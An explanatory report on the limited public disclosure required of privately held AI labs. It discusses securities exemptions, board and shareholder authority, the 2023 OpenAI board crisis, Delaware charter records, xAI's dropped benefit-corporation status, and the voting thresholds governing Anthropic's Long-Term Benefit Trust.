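# What outsiders can learn about the internal governance of privately held AI labs

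## Why private AI labs have to disclose so little

A privately held AI lab, or private lab, is a company that develops AI models and has not registered its shares for public trading. In the United States, such a company does not have to report regularly to the public on its finances, owners or directors. Some of the companies that build the most capable models are private, and others were until recently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has not yet done so.

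Such secrecy is ordinary. Most businesses are private, and few people care who sits on their boards. AI labs deserve more attention because they decide whether to begin a training run that may produce a model with dangerous abilities, whether to halt it, and whether to release the result. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, asked who "actually gets to say no" when commercial interests conflict with a commitment to develop AI responsibly. People without access to the company must first work out how they could tell who can start, stop or release a dangerous model.

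### Shareholders, directors and the chief executive

Shareholders own a corporation but do not manage it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, oversees that person's work and can dismiss them. The chief executive and staff run the business day to day. Unless the board has reserved a decision for itself, the chief executive or someone they have picked usually makes it, and that includes the decision to release a product.

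OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on November 17, 2023. But Altman returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Stokel-Walker recounts that most of the directors who had voted to fire him then left the board.

Votes do not always match ownership either. A company's charter, the certificate or articles of incorporation that it files with a state, creates its classes of shares and sets how many votes each class carries. Some companies have supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares. Suppose a company has 100 million shares. Its founders hold 10 million that carry ten votes each, and the rest carry one vote each. The founders own a tenth of the stock but have 100 million votes to everyone else's 90 million, so they can fill every board seat that all shareholders vote on together.

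A charter can also let one class of shares elect a set number of directors on its own, however small that class's share of the company's value. OpenAI shows that an equity stake can be a poor guide to who controls the board. Its commercial arm is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose with shareholders' interests. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the equity but can appoint and remove all of the company's directors, under an arrangement that Stokel-Walker traces to a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general.

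A company is also governed by its bylaws and by side agreements. Bylaws are internal rules on matters such as how the board calls meetings and how many directors must attend. Side agreements are contracts among the company and its investors that they do not file with the state. A side agreement may require shareholders to vote for a particular board nominee, or require an investor's consent before the company takes on debt or sells itself. Large investors in private companies routinely negotiate terms like these, so outsiders can learn only part of the arrangement from the charter.

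### Selling shares without a prospectus

By default, US securities law requires a company that sells shares to register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and give buyers a prospectus, which describes the company's business, finances and management. This requirement is meant to protect investors who could not otherwise find out what they were buying.

The law therefore lets a seller skip registration if the buyers are rich or professional enough to ask their own questions and bear their own losses. These "accredited investors" include most sizable institutions, as well as individuals with a net worth above $1 million (excluding their primary home) or an income above $200,000 a year. A lab that raises billions of dollars from venture funds, sovereign wealth funds and chip makers is selling only to accredited investors.

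How much a company must file when it sells shares privately depends on which exemption it uses. A sale under the general exemption for private offerings, section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933, requires no filing with the SEC. A sale under Regulation D, which most companies use because its conditions are clearer, requires only a short notice called Form D. Shares and options that a private company grants its employees usually fall under a third exemption, Rule 701, which also requires no filing. Above a certain volume of such grants, the company must give its employees financial statements, but these are not published.

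Private labs disclose information, sometimes in great detail, to the people whose money or labor they want. An investor about to put in a billion dollars can demand the bylaws, side agreements and a list of shareholders, and normally signs a confidentiality agreement in return. The exemptions don't entitle researchers, journalists or the public to the same documents.

These exemptions once suited mainly small companies, which had to go public when they needed large sums. Companies raised $588 billion through nearly 14,000 Regulation D offerings in 2009, and nearly $2.4 trillion through more than 34,000 in 2025. A lab can now raise enough privately to pay for data centers without publishing a prospectus.

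The pool of permitted buyers may grow further. In September 2026 the SEC (2026) asked for comment on letting people qualify as accredited investors by passing an exam or holding a credential such as a public accountant's license. That would let more people invest in private labs without giving the public any more information about them.

### When regular reporting begins

The exemptions cover the sale, while the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 governs what a company must report each year afterwards. A company comes under the Act when it makes a registered public offering, lists on a US exchange, or grows past a set number of shareholders. The first two are voluntary, and companies generally begin reporting only after they decide that the benefits of going public outweigh the costs, according to Cooley GO, a law firm's website for startups.

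Only the third can catch a company against its will. Under section 12(g) of the 1934 act, a company must register a class of shares if, at the end of its fiscal year, it meets both of these conditions, which the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024) sets out:

- it has more than $10 million in total assets; and
- the class has either 2,000 or more holders of record, or 500 or more holders of record who are not accredited investors.

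Any frontier lab passes $10 million in assets almost at once, so whether it must register its securities depends on the number of holders. (Banks face only the 2,000-holder test, according to the rule text in FindLaw's *Registration of securities; exemption from section 12(g)*.)

A company can easily keep that count low. A holder "of record" is a name on the company's own list of shareholders, and a fund counts as one holder however many people have invested in it. The company may also leave out people who received their shares under an employee compensation plan. Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees who own stock through such a plan, 150 institutional investors, and 40 pooled vehicles that each collect money from 200 wealthy individuals. About 11,000 individuals have a stake in the lab, but it has only 190 holders under the rule, less than a tenth of the threshold. A company that knows investors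 are using pooled vehicles mainly to get around the rule has to count the people behind them, but pooling money for other reasons is common and lawful.

The limit was stricter until 2012, when Congress raised it from 500 holders, accredited or not, and stopped counting employees. When Google went public in 2004, it was close to having to report even if it didn't list. A bill now in the House of Representatives would also exclude institutional investors from the count. According to *Small Business Relief Act* (2025), a page on the unofficial legislative tracker Congress Docket, the bill came out of committee in December 2025, and its last recorded action was in February 2026. If it became law, a lab that took money only from institutions and paid its staff in stock could grow to any size without reaching the limit.

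The disclosure test does not include a company's value, its revenue or the danger of its product. In November 2026, OpenAI was reportedly raising $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), but it still did not have to publish an annual report.

Even a lab that has decided to go public can keep its filings confidential for months. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC (Anthropic, 2026). Outsiders learned that a listing was possible, but not how many shares the company would sell, at what price, or how voting would work. The prospectus became public in October.

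### What a listed company must reveal about control

A listed company and its large shareholders must disclose information about control by set deadlines. The company files annual and quarterly reports, which its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify. It must also report certain events, often within four business days. The SEC's examples include the election or departure of directors, amendments to the charter and bylaws, changes in control, and the signing or ending of a material agreement. According to the law-firm site Securities Lawyer 101, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a registered class of shares must report the stake, and directors, officers and holders of more than 10% must report most of their trades within two business days.

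Item by item, the contrast with a private lab is stark.

| Matter | Listed US company | Private lab |
|---|---|---|
| Directors and top officers | Names, backgrounds and pay every year; elections and departures as they happen | Names on a Form D, if the company files one; no report when a director leaves |
| Large shareholders | Every holder above 5% of a registered class | Nothing |
| Share classes and votes | Charter, a description of each class, and any material change to holders' rights | Charter, filed with the state, which does not show who holds the shares |
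| Bylaws | Full text and amendments | Nothing |
| Deals with insiders | Transactions above $120,000 in which a director, executive officer, holder above 5% or close relative has a material interest | Nothing |
| Material agreements | Notice of signing or termination, and a copy | Nothing |
| Change of control | A report of the event | Nothing to the SEC; the state may receive merger papers |

The right-hand column describes legal duties. A private lab may publish more, and several have named their directors or described their structure in blog posts. But a company that volunteers information chooses what to include and when to update it, and its executives do not certify blog posts to a regulator. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge how well a company is governed because the law requires companies to publish so little.

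Disclosure by listed companies has limits too. Information is "material" if a reasonable investor would think it important. Investors care about who can sell the company or dilute their shares, but they may care much less about which committee can halt a training run. A listed company can also black out parts of an agreement before filing it. Even with Anthropic's prospectus public, Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit mandate that the company defer to its board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model. Listing a private lab would answer most questions about its votes and board seats, but it could easily leave unclear who decides whether to release such a model.

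Public companies may also have to disclose less in future. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting more companies file reduced disclosures. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a comment letter that reduced disclosure would become the default for about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC had analyzed. These companies could, for example, leave risk factors out of their periodic reports and say less about executive pay. A second proposal, the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), mainly concerns pay but would also amend rules on large shareholders, insider deals and the documents a company must attach to its filings. Neither proposal was in force at the start of December 2026. A smaller lab that goes public in a few years may have less to report than the table suggests.

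### Which developers are still private

OpenAI is the largest AI developer still privately held. In September 2026, Sam Altman said that its listing had been pushed back to 2027 and that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

Four smaller developers are less certain entries on the list: Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, which are American, and Mistral, which is French and subject to French company law. All four were private at the end of 2025, but young labs can change hands quickly, so their status may need checking for a later sale or listing.

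Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, are no longer privately held. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, the day its registration took effect, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). xAI became part of the rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, a record until Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

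Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company, and Meta, also listed, builds its models in-house. Investors in these companies can look up the parent's directors, large shareholders and supervoting shares, but the parent has no general duty to publish who runs the lab's internal reviews or who must approve a release. SpaceX's filings likewise cover control of SpaceX as a whole. Readers may learn little more from them about who at the former xAI can hold back a model than they would from a private company that published nothing.

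## What it means to hold authority over a lab's decisions

Journalists who write that someone "controls" an AI lab can mean several things. OpenAI's arrangements in late 2026, as Stokel-Walker describes them, include examples of most of these meanings.

The most direct form of authority is the right to decide. Sam Altman, as chief executive, decides whether an OpenAI model is safe enough to release, or names someone else to decide. Anyone he names holds delegated power, which looks like a right from day to day but can normally be taken back by whoever delegated it. For example, a head of safety who has approved every release for two years can still lose that power at short notice.

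A person with a veto can block a decision but cannot make one. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the Safety and Security Committee of the company's nonprofit can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. For preventing the release of dangerous models, a veto is nearly as good as the right to decide, if its holder hears about the model in time.

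Some people have no say over a release but can appoint or remove those who decide on it. The OpenAI Foundation can replace the company's directors, and the directors can replace Altman. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. These powers work slowly. They change who makes the next decision, or make the current decision-maker more careful, but they don't by themselves stop an imminent release.

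Finally, people can influence decisions they have no right to make. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and Altman is free to disagree. Ordinary employees have even less formal standing. Yet *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe staff getting their way against Greg Brockman, one of the company's most senior people.

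Formal authority is the legal right to make or block a lab's decisions, or to appoint or remove the people who make them. Influence, however strong, is not formal authority, and delegated power is formal authority only while the delegation lasts.

### Why a board with the last word may not decide much

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to decide from actual control over decisions, which it calls "real authority". "Effective authority" means the same thing without implying that legal rights are unreal. The paper's opening example is the ordinary company, where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

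Their explanation depends mainly on who has information. In their model, a boss, such as a board of directors, makes the final decision on which project to pursue, and a subordinate, such as the chief executive, proposes one. Each may or may not learn enough to tell good projects from bad. If the board understands the options, it picks its own favorite. If only the chief executive understands them, the board approves the proposal, because guessing would be worse. If neither understands them, no project goes ahead.

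Let *E* be the probability that the board is informed and *e* the probability that the chief executive is. The chief executive's choice goes through with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If the board understands one proposal in five and the chief executive understands nine in ten, the chief executive's choice prevails 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, even though the board could lawfully overrule every proposal. The board's own choice prevails 20% of the time, and the company does nothing in the remaining 8% of cases.

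A board may approve proposals it doesn't understand without being lazy or captured. Suppose its favorite project is worth 100 to it, and the chief executive's favorite is worth 70 to it on average, because their goals overlap a good deal. By approving what it doesn't understand, the board can expect 0.2 × 100 + 0.72 × 70 = 70.4. If it refused everything it didn't understand, it could expect only 20. But if the board thinks the typical proposal it hasn't studied would do harm, it should refuse by default. This is roughly what people ask of a lab's board when they want it to treat each new model as dangerous until shown otherwise.

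Aghion and Tirole argue that effective authority shifts to subordinates when a boss has too much to oversee and so understands less of it. Urgency has the same effect. When a product will soon be obsolete, a better choice has little time to bring benefits, so the boss checks less and approves more. They also note that directors who wait for the finished documents before getting involved usually have to approve the annual report as it stands. A board that first hears of a model two days before its launch is in the same position.

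Some boards can intervene only after the chief executive has acted. If the chief executive can launch without permission, the board may still be able to order a halt later, but doing so would lose revenue and embarrass the lab. Such a board will let small mistakes stand and act only on those that would do more harm than a halt. Aghion and Tirole call this "contingent delegation". An outsider who saw the board do nothing for years could not tell whether it was powerless or had not yet faced a mistake big enough to act on.

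Subordinates may also withhold information. In the model, subordinates whose goals are far from the boss's have reason to tell less to a boss who can overrule them than to one who can't. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared an AI model to skip an internal safety board. A review body can lose its say over a release this way while keeping all its formal powers.

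Aghion and Tirole's basic model leaves out quitting, which turned out to matter at OpenAI. It assumes that no decision leaves the subordinate worse off than quitting would. They say that quitting becomes a natural part of the model once the boss's preferred choice can badly hurt the subordinate. They also quote an older definition by the economist Herbert Simon, who held that a worker accepts a boss's authority only within an "area of acceptance". The boss can still give orders outside that area, but staff may quit rather than follow them.

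### OpenAI in November 2023

By the autumn of 2023, an outsider could have learned from public statements who could dismiss Altman. The nonprofit OpenAI, Inc. governed everything the company did. Its six board members were Altman, Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, who held no equity. Fast Company Middle East reported that Altman had said in June that he had no supervoting shares and that "The board can fire me."

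OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman without permission from Microsoft or any other owner, as Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, even though the nonprofit it governed owned only 2% of the operating company. Microsoft owned 49%, and other investors and employees owned another 49%, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. An outsider who knew all this would have predicted that the board could dismiss Altman, that nobody could lawfully overrule it, and that he would then be gone.

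On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman. In a statement published by OpenAI (2023), they said they did so because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, but meant to keep him as an employee. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman quit in protest and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had not expected the decision.

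Altman said two months later that he hadn't seriously thought of returning until some directors called him on Saturday morning, the day after his dismissal, according to Pringle (2024), in *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*. Investors pressed for his return, and Altman told them that he wanted a new board. Murati was also working to bring him back, so on Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The board had the power to appoint a chief executive and used it twice in three days, but neither appointee supported its decision to dismiss Altman.

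By the end of Monday, November 20, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). In the letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced, they demanded that all the directors resign after appointing two new lead independent directors, and that Altman and Brockman return. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it and said publicly that he regretted his part. The three independent directors had still not agreed to the demands. The board agreed to rehire Altman the next day.

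Of the people who signed, only Sutskever had a vote on who ran the company. The others could leave, and Microsoft made that much easier by saying it had a job for each of them and would match their pay. Quitting would still have been expensive. Altman said that a mass exit would have wiped out everyone's equity, which for many employees was most of their wealth. Nobody found out how many would have left, and the signers had written only that they "may choose to resign". But the directors had to consider that they might soon be governing a lab with almost no employees.

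Investors had less power than their money suggests. Venture capitalists usually hold board seats or votes in the companies they fund, but at OpenAI they had neither. Some took legal advice about suing. Paul Weitzel, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Reuters that they would have a "weak case", since the law gives directors wide latitude even for decisions that backfire. Another law professor, Minor Myers, thought employees had more leverage over the board than the venture capitalists did. Microsoft's strongest leverage was probably its job offer, which any rich competitor could have made without owning any shares.

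The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors had moved fast, without a full inquiry or advance notice to the people most affected, and had not expected to destabilize the company.

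WilmerHale also found that Altman was dismissed because of a loss of trust, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. Earlier press reports had said Altman and Sutskever disagreed over how quickly to commercialize potentially dangerous AI. Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the review because the company released only a summary (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster*, 2024). The two directors who oversaw the review, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had also joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, which doesn't make the findings wrong but is a reason to want to see the evidence.

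If the summary is right about the motive, the crisis tested whether a board could replace a chief executive and make the decision last, but not whether it could hold back a model. Staff might have accepted a three-month delay to one release, or they might have revolted over that too.

So an outsider reading the documents would have understood the law but mispredicted the outcome. The documents could not have shown how the staff would take the news, or that a large company stood ready to hire them all. Fuller disclosure would not necessarily have helped. Nvidia is a listed company and has the reporting duties that come with that. In November 2026 its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after President Trump, who is not a director, urged it to, according to Peck (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. In CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions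 about its board, experts said* (2026), one governance expert saw a "lack of courage" in the directors' decision.

### Two labs with the same charter

The main formal rights at OpenAI were public, but how people responded to them was surprising. A private lab can keep even the formal rights secret.

Imagine two labs, Alder and Birch, with identical charters. Each has a five-member board that can halt any release by majority vote. Holders of founders' shares elect three directors, holders of investors' shares elect two, and each group can replace its own directors at any time by a majority of its shares. In each lab, the chief executive holds 40% of the founders' shares and two co-founders hold 30% each.

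Both labs have a new model ready. At each lab, the chief executive and the investors' two directors want to release it, but both co-founders think it is dangerous.

At Alder, the founders can vote as they please. The co-founders together hold 60% of their share class, so they can fill all three founder seats with people who will vote to halt the model's release. Those three votes out of five are enough to block it.

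Birch's co-founders signed an agreement years ago, when the company was raising its first money, to vote their shares for whomever the chief executive nominates and to remove a director whenever the chief executive asks. The chief executive therefore fills the three founder seats, and the release goes ahead.

At Alder, the co-founders can stop a release that the chief executive wants, but at Birch they can't. The two labs have filed the same charter with the state, and Birch doesn't have to file its voting agreement anywhere. If both also sent the SEC a Form D, the two forms could list the same number of directors with the same job titles. An outsider who obtained every public document from both companies would have no reason to think the co-founders' powers differed.

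The agreement at Birch binds the people who elect the directors but not the directors themselves, who could vote to halt the release, then lose their seats and see the model released within days. The co-founders might also break their promise and force the chief executive to go to court. Effective authority at Birch could therefore end up with someone else. But the labs already differ in their formal authority, before anyone quits or threatens to.

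Private terms about votes also exist in practice. At Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, her vote on the board reportedly outweighs those of the other directors.

### Are formal documents any use?

Put together, Birch and OpenAI suggest a bleak argument about what outsiders can learn from a company's papers:

1. Outsiders want to know who could actually stop a dangerous release.
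2. That depends on effective authority, because a right that its holder can't make stick will not stop anything.
3. Effective authority can differ from formal authority, as it did at OpenAI.
4. Public documents may not even show who has formal authority, as at Birch.
5. So public documents say little about who could stop a dangerous release.

The premises are hard to dispute, but they don't quite support the conclusion. They show that outcomes can differ from what governance documents suggest. To conclude that outsiders can learn little from the documents, we would also need to know that this happens often, and two striking cases, one of them invented, can't establish that. Crises in which a board's decision collapses also make better stories than decisions that hold. When Apple pushed out Steve Jobs in the 1980s, he didn't return for about a decade, so a prediction based on the board's formal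 authority would have held up for years.

The documents also matter because formal rights settle what happens if people fail to agree, and everyone involved knows this while they are still talking. Suppose a chief executive wants to release a model on Monday and a safety committee wants three more months of testing. If the committee has a veto, the model can't be released without an agreement, so the chief executive has to offer something, perhaps six weeks of testing followed by a limited release. If the committee can only advise, the model goes out on Monday unless they agree otherwise, and the committee may be glad to get an extra week. No one casts a vote in either case, and the minutes might look much the same, but the model gets five more weeks of testing at the lab where the committee has a veto.

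The deal that ended the OpenAI crisis gives this reply some support. The staff letter demanded that every director resign, but Adam D'Angelo, one of the three holdouts, kept his seat under the terms OpenAI announced. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and the new directors promised an independent review. The old directors won these concessions even though 97% of the staff and the largest investor opposed them, most likely because only the board could lawfully appoint its successors. If Altman had held enough supervoting shares to choose the directors, he could have replaced them without negotiating, or they might never have tried to dismiss him.

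How much the old directors gained is debatable. People often open with demands they expect to trade away, so the gap between the letter and the deal may overstate the board's strength. Altman was also back on the board by March 2024, within four months of his return. The directors' formal rights seem to have secured them better terms for a while, but Altman, whom they had tried to remove, stayed in charge of the company.

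Aghion and Tirole's own theory also supports the view that formal authority matters. In their model, it affects who bothers to become informed, and so who ends up with effective authority. A subordinate whom the boss can't overrule has more reason to work hard to understand the options. By the same logic, a safety committee that lost its veto might soon stop studying models closely, and its advice would then deserve less weight. This is a prediction from theory. Aghion and Tirole offered only suggestive evidence for their own predictions, and said that firmer conclusions would need more thorough studies.

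On balance, the bleak argument is overstated, because a charter can rule out some answers about who holds authority. If a class of shares elects no directors, for example, its holders need some other way to influence the board. But a charter can't show that a person who appears to hold a power is free to use it, or that the staff would go along.

To learn who holds authority over a lab's decisions, an outsider needs evidence of how people behave. Aghion and Tirole suggest asking the people involved, checking whom decisions tend to benefit, counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, and finding out whose favor others seek. The count can mislead, because subordinates stop proposing things they expect to be rejected. Outsiders can rarely do any of this at a private lab at the time, but some of the evidence comes out later. For example, after Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's CEO,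 he publicly described the calls that directors had made to him the morning after they fired him.

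## What a company's charter shows and what it leaves out

A lab's charter is the only governing document that an outsider can be sure of getting. The state keeps it on file and sells copies to anyone, whether or not they own shares.

### Getting hold of one

A buyer first needs to know where the company is incorporated, which is often not the state where it has its offices. Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco but is a Delaware corporation, like most large American start-ups. xAI incorporated in Nevada.

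Delaware charges $10 for an online check of a company's status, or $20 with the filing history, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Accessing Corporate Information*. The history is worth the extra $10 because it shows when the company last filed, and so whether a copy of its charter circulating online is out of date.

The buyer then orders the document by mail or through the state's upload service. The order form in the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Instructions for properly completing a Certification Memo* has boxes for all charter documents, for a filing of a particular date, and for "restated forward", meaning the latest complete charter and any later amendments. Start-ups usually replace the whole charter when they raise money, so "restated forward" tends to give the current rules in the fewest pages. Ordering all the charter documents costs more but shows what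 changed.

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a plain copy of a charter costs $10 for the first page and $2 for each page after that, so a 26-page charter costs $60. A certified copy, which a court might want, costs $50 plus $2 for every page, or $102 for the same charter. One-hour service adds $1,000.

The same law lets the state supply only photocopies or page images. Nobody can download all of Delaware's charters or search them for a phrase. Someone who wanted to know which AI labs have supervoting shares would have to buy and read each lab's charter.

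Nevada's free online search shows a company's status and officers, according to the Nevada Secretary of State's *Commercial Recordings*. Copies cost $2 a page under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Miscellaneous fees*. Delaware sells copies of the annual reports in which corporations must name their directors. State records can thus supply a few names even when a company files no Form D.

### What has to be in it

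A reader interested in who controls a company can skip most of its charter. Long stretches cover dividends and what each class of shares receives if someone buys the company. The useful passages give the votes per share, the board seats each class fills, and the votes needed to amend the charter.

A Delaware company with more than one class of shares must state in its charter how many shares of each class it may issue and what powers and rights each class has. The charter may also require more than a simple majority of shareholders or directors for particular decisions.

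What a charter omits can also be informative. Under the Delaware Code, each share has one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, so a company whose charter has no clause on unequal votes has no supervoting shares, even if its founders have said it does. Similarly, a director can have more than one vote only if the charter provides for it, which matters for the reported arrangement at Thinking Machines Lab.

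A company's charter gives the maximum number of shares the company may issue in each class, but not how many it has issued or who holds them. A reader can learn that founders' shares carry ten votes each without learning whether the founders have 20% of the votes or 80%.

Some clauses also depend on events that the public can't see. The Delaware Code allows this as long as the charter makes clear how those events affect the clause. Anthropic's charter, for example, set the date on which the Long-Term Benefit Trust's powers would be fully phased in as the earlier of May 24, 2027, and eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. To work out the date, a reader had to know whether and when the board had made that determination.

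A public benefit corporation must also name its public benefit in its charter. The first version of Anthropic's charter, from 2021, committed it to develop AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced this with "the long term benefit of humanity", as Willison (2026) found by comparing copies that another reader had posted. The wording could matter in a dispute, but both versions are so broad that it is hard to think of a model release that only one of them would allow.

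### What the company keeps to itself

A company doesn't have to file any of the following with Delaware:

- its bylaws;
- the stock ledger, which lists the holders and how many shares each one has;
- voting agreements, in which shareholders promise each other how they will vote;
- investors' rights agreements, which may give investors a say over particular decisions;
- the agreement behind a trust that holds its shares;
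- board minutes and resolutions, including any that hand release decisions to a committee.

Shareholders have a right to see some of what the charter leaves out, but people without shares do not. The Delaware Code lets shareholders inspect the ledger, the bylaws and certain minutes if they make a written demand under oath and have a purpose related to their interest as shareholders. The company may then restrict how they use the documents.

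Delaware has long allowed shareholders to commit their votes by private contract, provided they put it in writing and sign it. The agreement among Birch's co-founders in the earlier example would have to meet only those two requirements.

Until 2024, contracts that restrict the company itself were less legally secure. Delaware law puts the board in charge of the company, and a contract that requires an investor's consent before the board can act takes away some of that authority. In a 2024 case about the investment bank Moelis & Company, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that certain terms of this kind had to be in the charter, according to Morris Nichols' *2024 Amendments to the DGCL & Delaware's Alternative Entity Statutes*. The judge did not object to the founder having most of these powers. According to PierFerd's *Moelis and its aftermath*, the bank could have granted them by amending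 its charter or by issuing a "golden share", which carries governance rights but no economic ones.

If the ruling had stood as the general rule, it would have moved many control terms into the charter, which anyone can buy. But within a month the legislature had a bill to reverse it, and the governor signed the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024) on July 17. A company can now promise a current or future shareholder that it won't take a specified action, or that it will get a named person's consent first, without putting the promise in its charter.

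In principle, a lab could promise its largest investor not to suspend a commercial model for more than 30 days without that investor's approval, and the public would have no way of knowing about the promise. The lab's directors would still have the votes to order a longer halt, but doing so would put the company in breach of contract.

Under the Delaware Code, nobody can enforce such a promise against the company if it conflicts with the charter or would have been illegal as a charter term. A charter clause that gives the board general power to act doesn't create a conflict, but a more specific clause can. If the charter gave a safety trust a veto over releases, for example, a side agreement could not take it away. Protections in a lab's charter are therefore stronger than similar ones in a contract or policy, and they are also easier to check.

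In *Seavitt v. N-able* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a company can't give a private contract the force of a charter merely by mentioning the contract in its charter. Otherwise, the parties could in effect amend the charter by rewriting the contract, without the shareholder vote that the law requires. Since the amendment to Delaware's corporation law, companies have had less reason to try this, because the contract is often valid without support from the charter.

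### xAI's change of status

xAI incorporated in Nevada on March 9, 2023, as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. A printout from that April, the Nevada Secretary of State's *Filing History* (2023), shows what a visitor to the free search page would have seen: two filings, both from the first day, and the company type "Domestic Corporation (78)". The number refers to Nevada's general chapter on corporations, while benefit corporations have a chapter of their own, 78B. To learn that xAI was one, the visitor would have had to read its articles.

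The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explained that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its social and environmental impact every year and to publish a report.

By May 2024, xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation. A Nevada benefit corporation declares that status in its articles, so xAI had to file the change with the state, where anyone could have found it. CNBC broke the story only in August 2025, after a legal advocacy group came across the filing. In May 2025, Elon Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

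The change went unreported for about 15 months, although anyone could have discovered it by ordering the filing at $2 a page. Lack of interest in the company can't explain this, because Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made his own company's public commitments obviously relevant. 512 Pixels' *xAI No Longer a Public Benefit Corporation* quotes CNBC's Lora Kolodny, who noted that he was suing OpenAI over the alleged betrayal of its founding mission. The description had been correct in 2023, and most likely people had checked it once, or had read someone who had, and saw no reason to check again.

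MediaPost reports that xAI did not deliver the annual impact reports required of it as a benefit corporation. A missing report can mean that a company is breaking the reporting rule or that the rule no longer applies to it, and either would have been a reason to check the state's records.

The change did not affect shareholders' votes, but it relieved the directors of a duty to consider the public. It is hard to say how much this mattered in practice. MediaPost, following CNBC, points out that xAI began powering its Memphis data center with dozens of gas turbines a month after the change. The timing suggests a connection, but a board that still had the old duty might well have approved the turbines too, since directors can weigh the public's interests, as the duty requires, and still go ahead.

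### Three readings of Anthropic's charter

Anthropic's structure attracted closer attention than xAI's because the company presented its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a check on commercial pressure. The Trust elects directors through Class T, a special class of shares that *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls the foundation of the arrangement. But Anthropic also disclosed that shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent if "sufficiently large supermajorities" agreed, and it did not publish how large.

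Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies on the site AI Lab Watch, thought this might leave the Trust with no real power. In a post there, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In June 2024 he ordered the charter and its past versions from Delaware, posted copies online, and reported the missing numbers in another post there, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

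He found two ways shareholders could approve a charter amendment that altered the Trust's shares. They could meet a threshold in each of three groups, or a single higher threshold across all voting shares. Both ways became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust's powers were due to be fully phased in.

| Shares that must approve | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
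| Route 1: founders' voting common shares | More than half | At least 75% |
| and Series A preferred shares | More than half | At least 50% |
| and all other voting preferred shares | More than half | At least 75% |
| Route 2: all voting shares together | At least 75% | At least 85% |

Neither the Class T shares nor non-voting preferred shares count toward these totals.

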